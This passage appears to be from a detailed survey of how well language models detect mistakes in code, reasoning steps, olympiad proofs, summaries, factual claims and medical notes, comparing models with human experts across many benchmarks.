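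Peng and colleagues then read the verdicts that three leading models got wrong. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was the lenient one, accepting partial reasoning and near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient on both.

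Different base rates could explain part of this. The correct answer is "not satisfied" for only 17% of the coding checks, compared with 61% of the report checks. A model therefore has few chances to be too lenient on the coding records and many to be too strict, so even with a constant threshold its mistakes would shift toward strictness there, as GPT-5.4's did. Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes shifted the opposite way, so its results are better evidence that the threshold itself depends on the task.

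A prompt meant to correct a bias can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. On a fifth of the coding checks, telling the models to count a requirement as satisfied only if it was met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5 27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A plausible reason is that Qwen had been too lenient and Kimi had not. The sample probably contained only about 30 unsatisfied requirements, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

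In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that whether a checker errs more by accepting wrong solutions or by rejecting correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its general type. Programs that compare final answers tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, while unit tests tend to accept faulty programs. Language models that check a solution against a reference answer lean towards accepting it. In one study, such a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But another model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

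The text that accompanies a response can change how much a detector flags. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied only an attached account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. This ranged from no account to a detailed one falsely stating that the assistant had verified the broken requirement.

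The detectors reported errors more often when they were given a confident account. Average recall was 99.3% without an account and 100% with the most detailed one. In the model most affected, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, which lowers J (recall minus the false alarm rate) from about 0.4 to about 0.04. Two Claude models barely changed.

In half of the trials, the reviews did not show which restaurant they were about, and the models cited this problem in about 60% of their false alarms in those trials. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced the false alarms, but the susceptible models still raised some, and they raised more when the account was longer.

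Chen and colleagues interpret the change as a shift in threshold, not a loss of discrimination. That is plausible, but recall was already so close to its maximum that the experiment cannot cleanly separate the two. All five models would have looked nearly perfect if judged on recall alone.

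## Mistakes in mathematical and logical reasoning

In 2023, language models did badly at finding mistakes that people without special training could find reliably. The evidence came from BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Tyen and colleagues collected from PaLM 2, a Google model. The problems cover five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, doing arithmetic in several steps, and closing a string of brackets correctly (the "Dyck languages" task). A detector had to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there was none, and only an exact match counted as correct.

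One solution sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa" but leaves "hypochlorite" out of the list. The final answer puts all four words in the right order, so checking only the answer would not reveal the mistake.

At least three people labelled each solution in four of the tasks, and a program did most of the labelling for the bracket task. The annotators had guidelines but no special expertise. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979 on every task (1 is perfect agreement).

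GPT-4 was the best detector, averaging 39.8% across the tasks when it checked a whole solution at once and 52.9% when it checked one step at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged only 10.4% on whole solutions. A detector that always answered "no mistake" would score between 2% and 21%, depending on the task, because that share of the solutions had no mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo was within a point of this baseline on four of the five tasks, which suggests that it rarely flagged a mistake.

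Judging each step separately gives a detector more chances to find a mistake, but also more chances to raise a false alarm, and accuracy on the mistake-free solutions fell. The best prompt also depended heavily on the task. When GPT-4 had to reason about every step before judging it, it reached 90.7% on swapped objects but only 10.3% on ordering from clues. (All the prompts included three worked examples, so the experiment was not strictly zero-shot.)

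Giving a model the location of each mistake improved its answers on all five tasks and did little harm to answers that were already right. Tyen and colleagues therefore attributed failed self-correction mainly to models' inability to find mistakes.

### The same test with reasoning models

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested reasoning models on BIG-Bench Mistake. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "best 2023 result" is the highest accuracy any model reached with any of Tyen and colleagues' prompts.

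| Task | GPT-4, whole solution | Best 2023 result | Qwen3 30B: ordinary / reasoning version | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 82.9 / 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 / 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 15.2 / 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Ordering from clues | 40.7 | 75.0 | 57.2 / 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 2.8 / 50.8 | 64.3 |

von Recum and colleagues compare the new models with GPT-4's whole-solution scores, and by that measure o3 gained 44 points on average. Compared with the best 2023 results, it gained 24. The smaller figure is somewhat unfair to o3, because it picks the best model and prompt for each task after the fact, but it shows that part of the apparent progress comes from a weak choice of prompt for GPT-4.

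Even so, the rerun contradicts the claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors, at least for the best models and mistakes of this kind. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output got 25.0% on ordering from clues, well below GPT-4. The two versions of Qwen3 30B were almost equal on arithmetic and swapped objects, so reasoning training cannot explain all of the progress on those two tasks.

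Word sorting was still a weakness for o3, which got about a third of the items wrong on a task where untrained people almost never disagreed. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than o3, which dates from April 2025. But as with ReaLMistake, they may have seen the public labels in training.

### Olympiad solutions, step by step

PaLM 2's mistakes are easier to spot than those a strong model makes on a hard problem. Hard2Verify, the test set by Pandit and colleagues, contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. The annotation took over 500 hours. The annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, worked with the official solutions at hand and marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong.

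They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, or if it used a result without stating and justifying it properly. This strict standard avoids crediting a solution that suggests a proof without giving one, but one early mistake can cause a long run of steps to be marked wrong.

Pandit and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class and report balanced accuracy (A) and balanced F1 (F), the ordinary and harmonic means of the success rates on correct and on wrong steps. Together, these are enough to recover the recall and the false alarm rate:

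recall = A − √(A(A − F))

false alarm rate = 1 − A − √(A(A − F))

The formulas assume that a detector is more accurate on correct steps than on wrong ones, which fits the paper's finding that detectors accept too much. The table shows the rates calculated for steps, then the published balanced accuracy on the other two tasks.

| Detector | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Judging the whole solution | Naming the first wrong step |
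|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 5% | 81.9% | 66.0% |
| o3 | 62% | 5% | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 2% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

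On Hard2Verify, the weakest detectors accepted almost everything. The stronger ones found far more of the wrong steps with only modestly more false alarms, so they were better at telling wrong steps from correct ones. In ReaLMistake's claim-checking task, however, weak models tended to flag too many errors and the strongest models too few. Evidently, neither weak nor strong models have a fixed bias towards answering "error" or "no error".

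Scores for whole solutions are higher partly because the grading is more lenient. A solution counts as wrong if any step is wrong, and the detector gets credit for flagging any step in a wrong solution, even a correct step.

Pandit and colleagues give two examples of errors that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly good open model, missed. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro generalized an equality after showing it for a single input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. The sentences in such a proof may all be true, so detecting the error requires checking for missing cases.

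Some models find the first wrong step more accurately when asked to label every step than when asked for the first error directly. When the researchers had GPT-5 label every step and took the first one it flagged, balanced accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5% to 66.1%. Some weaker models had lower balanced F1 scores with this method, so a tester needs to try both prompts on the detector being tested.

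The paper also argues that checking a solution is easier than writing one. When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude judged their own solutions, they nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that accepted every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as it had written correctly, so the result shows little more than that the models did better than that.

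### A newer run, and research papers

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution in Hard2Verify and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. With Pandit and colleagues' prompt, the model found about 90% of the wrong steps. Pooling runs this way can only add flags, which raises both recall and false alarms, so this figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 79%.

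The paper's own method first has the model rewrite a proof as a set of small blocks, each with its premises, argument and conclusion. The model then checks each block separately, and a final step filters out objections that don't matter. On Hard2Verify, this method also found about 90% of the wrong steps but raised fewer false alarms.

The paper's example shows why blocks might help. A proof establishes that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero members of the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim, since the set could contain 1 and −2. Someone reading the whole proof may miss the change, but it is easier to see when the premise is next to the argument that uses it.

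Barkallah and colleagues also tested the methods on 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. The block method found clearly more of these errors than plain judging did. The false alarm figures are upper limits, since the papers may contain other errors that their authors never disclosed.

The idea of separate blocks comes from formal proofs. A computer mechanically checks every step of a proof written in Lean, so the proof doesn't need a judge of this kind.

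### Agreement on averages and on single proofs

Olympiad graders usually grade a proof from 0 to 7. A grade gives more information than a verdict of correct or incorrect, but any grade below 7 implies that something is wrong or missing. Many automatic graders also receive a reference solution and a marking scheme, which makes the task easier than zero-shot error detection.

Google's ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) compared it with human experts on 840 proofs, one by each of 14 models for each of 60 problems. The linear correlation between the models' average grades from ProofAutoGrader and from the experts was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. For 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the advanced problems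 was 0.87.

The grades agreed less closely on single proofs. Luong and colleagues sorted all 840 pairs of grades into four classes (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect) and found that ProofAutoGrader most often confused "partial" with "incorrect". That confusion would be harmless in a yes-or-no detector, because both classes mean "error". Other failures were more serious. The paper reports that the grader often misses plausible false steps, and gives the example of a proof that argued, in effect, that if A is at least as large as both B and C, then B must be at least as large as C.

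ProofAutoGrader could also be too harsh. One model solved a problem by a new method, but its main lemma left out a necessary condition. The rest of the proof worked once that condition was supplied, so the human expert gave the solution 6 out of 7. ProofAutoGrader marked the entire solution as wrong.

A separate test of 1,000 proofs comes closer to zero-shot detection, since the models saw only the problem and the proof. They had to choose among the same four classes, which were about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate of the five models, o3, chose the right class for 54.0% of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%.

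The low accuracy on single proofs does not contradict the correlations of 0.96 and 0.93. The models in the second test had no reference solution, and averaging hides a great deal of error. Suppose that a grader's random error on a typical proof is about 2 points out of 7, which is poor. Over 30 problems, the error in a model's average shrinks to about 2/√30, or 0.4 points. According to the experts, the 14 models' averages on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The expected correlation is then

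1.2 / √(1.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.95

A grader could be wrong by 2 points on most proofs and still rank the models almost perfectly. The models' wide range of ability makes this much easier. Google's Gemini Deep Think was far ahead of the others, and without it the same calculation gives about 0.89.

Correlation also does not measure whether a grader is consistently too generous, because adding a point to every average would not change it. Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader tends to grade too high, and recommend using it alongside human checking when individual grades matter.

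### ProofGrader and its mistakes

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces another automatic grader, ProofGrader, which gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and combines the grades. On 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, its median grade differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and was within one point 77.7% of the time. Two experts who graded the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

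With the reference solution and marking scheme, a single run of o3 scored within one point of the experts in 76.5% of cases. Without them, this fell to 49.5%, and o3 overscored bad proofs the most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too many.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether graders have trouble with proofs written by their own model family. The table shows the average absolute error in points for three single-run graders, with the average signed error in brackets. A positive signed error means the grader was too generous on average.

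| Grader's model | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 (−0.37) | 0.78 (+0.31) | 0.99 (−0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 (−0.09) | 1.62 (+1.42) | 1.18 (+0.45) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 (+0.23) | 1.43 (+0.96) | 1.50 (+0.99) |

Each grader was least accurate on its own family's proofs. Differences in difficulty do not explain this, because the average error over all three graders was about the same for each set of proofs (1.18, 1.28 and 1.22). Gemini and R1 were too generous to their own proofs, but o3 was slightly too harsh on its own, so the errors did not always favour the grader's own work.

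ProofAutoGrader runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four of the 14 models it graded were versions of Gemini. Three of those four had the highest expert grades on the advanced problems, so giving them extra points would hardly have lowered the correlation between ProofAutoGrader's grades and the experts'.

Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least some of ProofGrader's runs had been off by 2 points or more. It gave too much credit about as often as too little. It gave too much to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced methods, even when a central claim was false. It also treated some fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, as small gaps in the justification. It gave too little credit when it penalized an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, counted the same flaw twice or required a justification for every small detail.

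Agreement with the experts also depends on using their marking scheme. When the researchers replaced it with a newly generated one, o3's grades moved further from the experts', even though the experts had been told not to follow the scheme rigidly. Some of ProofGrader's success therefore comes from access to the way these experts divided up the points, as well as from its ability to assess proofs.

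### Forty-eight olympiad solutions with inserted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors by hand. For each of the 48 altered solutions, they picked a target grade at random and chose errors that would lower the score to that grade. The most common of the 71 errors were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18). Two annotators then graded every solution.

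This gives good control over the errors, but the errors are not natural. A grader with the reference solution also has an unusual advantage, because it can look for places where the two texts differ.

The study's main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which suits grades because it punishes large disagreements much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the grades) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

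A difference of 1 point adds 1 to the sum of squares, and a difference of 4 points adds 16. The chance value is the sum expected if the two graders' grades were paired at random. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike a correlation, kappa falls if one grader is consistently more generous.

The two experts' kappa was 0.76. The table shows how well ten of the models agreed with the human grades, first for a single grade and then for the rounded average of 16 grades. Where a model has a reasoning mode, the figures are for that mode.

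| Model | With reference and scheme: one grade / average of 16 | Without them: one grade / average of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.37 / 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.39 / 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.39 |
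| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.44 / 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

No model reached a kappa of 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the highest kappa was 0.53. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there are only 48 solutions and a model's kappa can shift by 0.1 or more between the two ways of combining grades.

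The newest models in the study belong to the DeepSeek V4 family, from April 2026. The other results on proofs and olympiad solutions, except those for GPT-5.4 mini, come mostly from 2025 models. They are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

The gap between 0.69 and 0.76 probably understates the experts' lead. The experts differed from each other by 0.62 points on average and were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 16 of its grades averaged, was the best model on both measures, but it was off by 1.23 points on average and within one point on 73% of the solutions.

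The published kappas are also hard to reconcile with the mean squared differences. DeepSeek V4 Flash's single grades had a mean squared difference of about 4.3 and a kappa of 0.64, which implies a mean squared difference of about 12 expected by chance. The experts' mean squared difference was about 1.2, so with a similar chance value their kappa would be about 0.9 rather than the published 0.76. The published figure may be an average of separate kappas for each problem, but the paper does not make this clear.

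Most models gave too many points when they had the marking scheme. The average excess was 3.1 points for GPT-4o, 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.0 for GPT-5. Without the scheme, GPT-5 gave 0.9 points too few, while Gemini 3 Pro still gave too many.

Adding a reference solution and marking scheme worsened the performance of some models, including Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 8B. Ospanov and colleagues found that the smaller models often failed to follow the reference solution and awarded most of the points on each line of the marking scheme. In Ma and colleagues' study, however, all six models improved with a marking scheme, so the benefit seems to depend on both the model and the proofs.

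The models did better on a second set of 200 solutions, into which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted the errors. Given the reference and marking scheme, DeepSeek V3.2 produced averaged grades that had a kappa of 0.77 with the intended grades, close to the 0.78 for human experts who graded 50 of these solutions. However, the errors were probably easier to match to the marking scheme because a model had written them for that purpose.

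### Choosing a grade as a bandit problem

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a better way to use the same models. They treat the eight possible grades as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without playing the bad ones too often.

The model first writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair a defended grade is, on a scale from 1 to 5. After rating each grade once, the method repeatedly chooses the grade with the highest value of

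average rating + c × √(2 ln t / n)

where the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, t is the number of the current round, and n is how often the judge has already rated that grade. The second term is larger for grades with few ratings, so the method does not dismiss them too early. The constant c, set to 0.25 in the main experiment, controls how much it explores.

With 16 rounds, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a majority vote over 16 ordinary grades. Qwen3.5 27B improved from 0.30 to 0.57 and Kimi K2.5 from 0.28 to 0.35. DeepSeek V4 Flash, already the best of the four, improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The large gains suggest that some models are better at recognising a fair grade than at producing one. But the method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme to judge the defences against, so it cannot help a zero-shot detector that has only the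 problem and the proof.

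## Factual and medical errors

A detector can check a factual statement against a text in the prompt, such as the article a summary is based on, or against what it learned in training. ReaLMistake's claim-checking task involves the first kind of check, and its answerability task involves the second.

When the prompt includes a source, the detector can find statements the source doesn't support without knowing whether the source is true. It may still misread a passage, overlook a detail or accept weak evidence as support, but more careful reading can fix all of these errors.

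When a detector works from memory and has the same fact wrong as the writer, as in the Grieg crater case, careful reading does not help because the response matches the detector's memory. Search can help by supplying a text to compare with, if the detector finds the right page and uses it.

### Summaries and their sources

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of machine-written news summaries. The zero-shot prompt asked for an explanation and the first unsupported passage, or "none". On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, GPT-5 Mini's verdicts matched the experts' labels 88.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's matched 86.9% of the time. Only 18.4% of the summaries contain an error, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 81.6%, not far below either model.

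The other set, QAGS-C, has 235 summaries, about half of them with errors. Three experts labelled every sentence. The models scored 86.0% and 87.7% on this set. Two adjudicators then re-examined the 41 summaries on which the label and the two models did not all agree. The published breakdown of their decisions is enough to calculate recall and false alarm rates under both the original and the adjudicated labels.

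| Detector | Recall: original / revised labels | False alarm rate: original / revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 82% / 83% | 10% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% / 94% | 14% / 1% |

The revised labels are somewhat biased towards the models. The adjudicators could read both models' explanations, and when they could not agree, the models had two of the five votes. They also did not recheck summaries that were labelled correct and that both models had accepted. Any errors in those summaries still count as correct text, so the 1% is probably too low. However, GPT-5 Mini's recall hardly depends on which labels are right, and it is far higher than GPT-4's on claim-checking in ReaLMistake. The tasks differ a great deal (these summaries average 49 words), so progress probably explains only part of the gap.

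Human labels can also be too unreliable to show how good a detector is. In *Real-World Summarization*, two groups of crowd workers checked one-sentence hotel advertisements against longer descriptions, and the passages they marked overlapped little. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, which included an advertisement promising views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Experts at the travel company trivago later reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32.

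The two human groups marked 320 and 315 passages, while GPT-4o marked 556 and Gemma 3 marked 178. GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked very few passages, but those were accurate. GPT-4o's overlap with the human groups, measured by F1, was between 0.19 and 0.29, mostly below the groups' low overlap with each other. These overlap scores are weak evidence of any model's accuracy, since more than half of the human marks may be wrong. The difference in how many passages the models marked is more informative because it does not depend on the human labels.

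### Checking from memory

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) studied 800 chatbot answers from real conversations in 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%), and 157 of these conflicted with known facts. The researchers concluded that language models without extra tools were not yet good enough to detect such errors in practice.

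The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.59 and an average pairwise F1 of 0.74. A broad definition of hallucination may be partly responsible. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, the answer was labeled a "hallucination" because it did not address the question, although a detector looking for false statements would reasonably not flag it.

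*Facts are Harder Than Opinions (2025)* tested five models on 61,514 claims and allowed them to give no verdict. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must exclude unanswered claims, which means GPT-4o judged roughly 42% of all claims correctly. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 63.8% but answered about 90% of the time, so it judged about 57% of all claims correctly. GPT-4o is still the better choice if a person will check the claims it doesn't answer.

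Facts that change after a model's training are a clear case of shared false belief, since every model trained before the change has learned the old value. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, including footballers' transfers, company results and new warnings on drug labels. They asked models whether a claim was accurate, using the current value in one version of each claim and the outdated value in the other. Without search, accuracy on the claims that models answered ranged from 46% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

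### What search changes

Search made a large difference in the same experiment. The table shows percent accuracy on these claims. In every row but the last, the models chose from the same ten search results, which always included the right page.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6 | 93.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 85.4 |
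| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own web search | 55.7 | 97.5 |

Many of the remaining mistakes came from models that searched but did not read the results. In August 2026, Luna checked the claim that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal, which was false because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and accepted the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

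Across all the tasks Walters and colleagues set, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. This comparison alone does not show that reading helps, because models may skip the pages on harder questions. A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the page in the search results, and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. The gpt-oss-20b model went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3 8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, and so still accepted some outdated claims when the correct text was in the prompt.

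In another task, which is closer to checking a whole response, the models received a short list of statements about a person or a drug and had to find the one that was outdated and therefore false. GLM-5.3-Flash missed it 1.9% of the time, Luna 4.9% and Qwen3 8B 33.1%. When the prompt asked only for sources to be added to the list, most of the models failed to report the false statement more often. For gpt-oss-120b, the share rose from 17% to 66%. A model that looks up every statement may therefore not report an error unless asked to.

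Search helps less with some other kinds of claim. On the legal claims in *CaseFacts (2026)*, a model's accuracy was 60.0% from memory and 57.4% with open web search, which sometimes returned cases that were only loosely relevant. The difference is small and could be chance, but there is no sign that search helped. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking (2025)* tested 15 models on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and concluded that they need curated context to check such claims reliably. One likely reason is that a footballer's club is a single fact that is easy to look up, whereas checking a legal or political claim may require finding and interpreting several sources.

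### MEDEC: two doctors and several models

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison with medical experts. Each of its 3,848 clinical texts is either correct or contains one error in a diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step in care or the organism causing an infection. People inserted the errors on purpose, and the texts are not model responses, so the results may not carry over to mistakes that models make.

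Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions. Annotators added one of the answer options to the description of the case, using a wrong option to create an error. The other 488 are real notes from hospitals in Washington state. Medical students altered half of them, and each altered passage had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A reader can find many of the hospital errors by checking the note for contradictions, while finding the exam errors takes more medical knowledge.

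In the zero-shot prompt, the model was told that the text was either correct or contained one error. It had to return "CORRECT" or the number of the faulty sentence with a corrected version. Two doctors did the same task on 569 of the 925 test notes, just over half of which contain an error.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of the models that Ben Abacha and colleagues tested, at 70.2%. The doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6%. The table also includes GPT-4.1, which Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues tested later with a slightly longer prompt in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025). All the figures except accuracy and GPT-4.1's false alarm rate are calculated from published results. The calculated figures for the doctors are estimates that assume their notes had the same mix of errors as the full test set.

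| | Accuracy | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 81% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 63% | 22% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 64% | 28% | 1.0 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |

OpenAI's o1-preview had higher recall than either doctor on every type of error, but it also flagged well over half of the correct notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues call this a substantial problem with precision, which is true of the model as they prompted it. But its d′ was higher than Claude's and probably higher than Doctor 2's, so its main fault was a very low threshold for flagging notes. In the simple signal detection model, a detector with a d′ of 1.4 could reach about 75% accuracy on this test with a better threshold.

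The answer key is also open to dispute. Ahmed and colleagues report that the two doctors agreed on only 69.0% of the 242 notes they both checked. One disputed note describes a 50-year-old woman with weakness, heartburn and mild anaemia who has a test for hidden blood in her stool. The key counts this as an error because she should have had an endoscopy. Doctor 2 and Claude found nothing wrong. Doctor 1 flagged the note for a lack of follow-up after an earlier biopsy, and several models flagged it because of a vitamin supplement. These flags all count as correct verdicts, even though their reasons differ from the key's. When an exam question asks for the best next step, a wrong option can still be a reasonable thing to do, so treating it as an "error" makes some items ambiguous.

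### Newer models on MEDEC

With a zero-shot prompt, models from 2025 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ahmed and colleagues measured 67.6% for GPT-5. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports that, with the original prompt, GPT-5 scored 66.9%, Grok 4 67.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.7%.

GPT-5 seems to have had the same problem as o1-preview. Its zero-shot recall was not published, but when Ahmed and colleagues added ten worked examples to the prompt, it found about 96% of the errors and flagged about 55% of the correct notes. The two models also had almost identical zero-shot accuracy, about 72% on the exam cases and 58% on the hospital notes.

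Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did better on the exam cases because it had seen similar public material in training. This cannot explain every model's results, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the hospital notes (71.9%) than on the exam cases (62.5%). Some models may be more likely to flag the abbreviations and irregular style of hospital notes, but neither study tests this.

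Myles and colleagues then used a language model to improve the prompt. Over many rounds, the model read GPT-5's verdicts on labelled notes, along with the right answers, and rewrote the prompt. The final version includes instructions to be conservative and not to replace one acceptable choice with another, as well as some specific medical advice, such as which bacterium usually causes a certain heart valve infection. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, which is between the two doctors' scores, and the accuracy of the open model Qwen3 32B rose from 57.8% to 69.0%.

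This result is no longer strictly zero-shot, because the instructions were developed using more than 2,000 labelled notes. Much of the improvement probably came from a higher threshold for flagging errors. False alarms fell substantially and recall fell slightly, and the calculation for o1-preview suggests that a better threshold alone could add 7 or 8 points. GPT-5 also improved on the hospital notes, a kind not used for tuning, from 57.6% to 72.9%, still a little below both doctors (76.0% and 77.2%).

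The original prompt therefore made GPT-5 look considerably worse at this task than it was. These results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with the doctors. *MedGuards (2026)* describes a newer benchmark, MedErrBench, which has 2,506 clinical texts in English, Chinese and Arabic and ten categories of error instead of five.

### Why missing content is hard to notice

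MEDEC's errors are incorrect statements in the text, but responses can also fail by leaving something out, as GPT-4's version of the Marla problem did. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of omissions and other errors. They had a model write step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, was acceptable. They left some of this reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

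Each of 800 crowd workers judged one piece of reasoning, and six models that can read images judged the same material. The table shows how often the workers and models reported an error.

| Change to the reasoning | People | Models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the unaltered reasoning, so 39% is an overestimate of their ability to notice omissions. Giving the models more attempts made little difference. In a follow-up with five attempts per item, they caught the omission at least once in only 42% of cases, but caught every contradiction on all five attempts.

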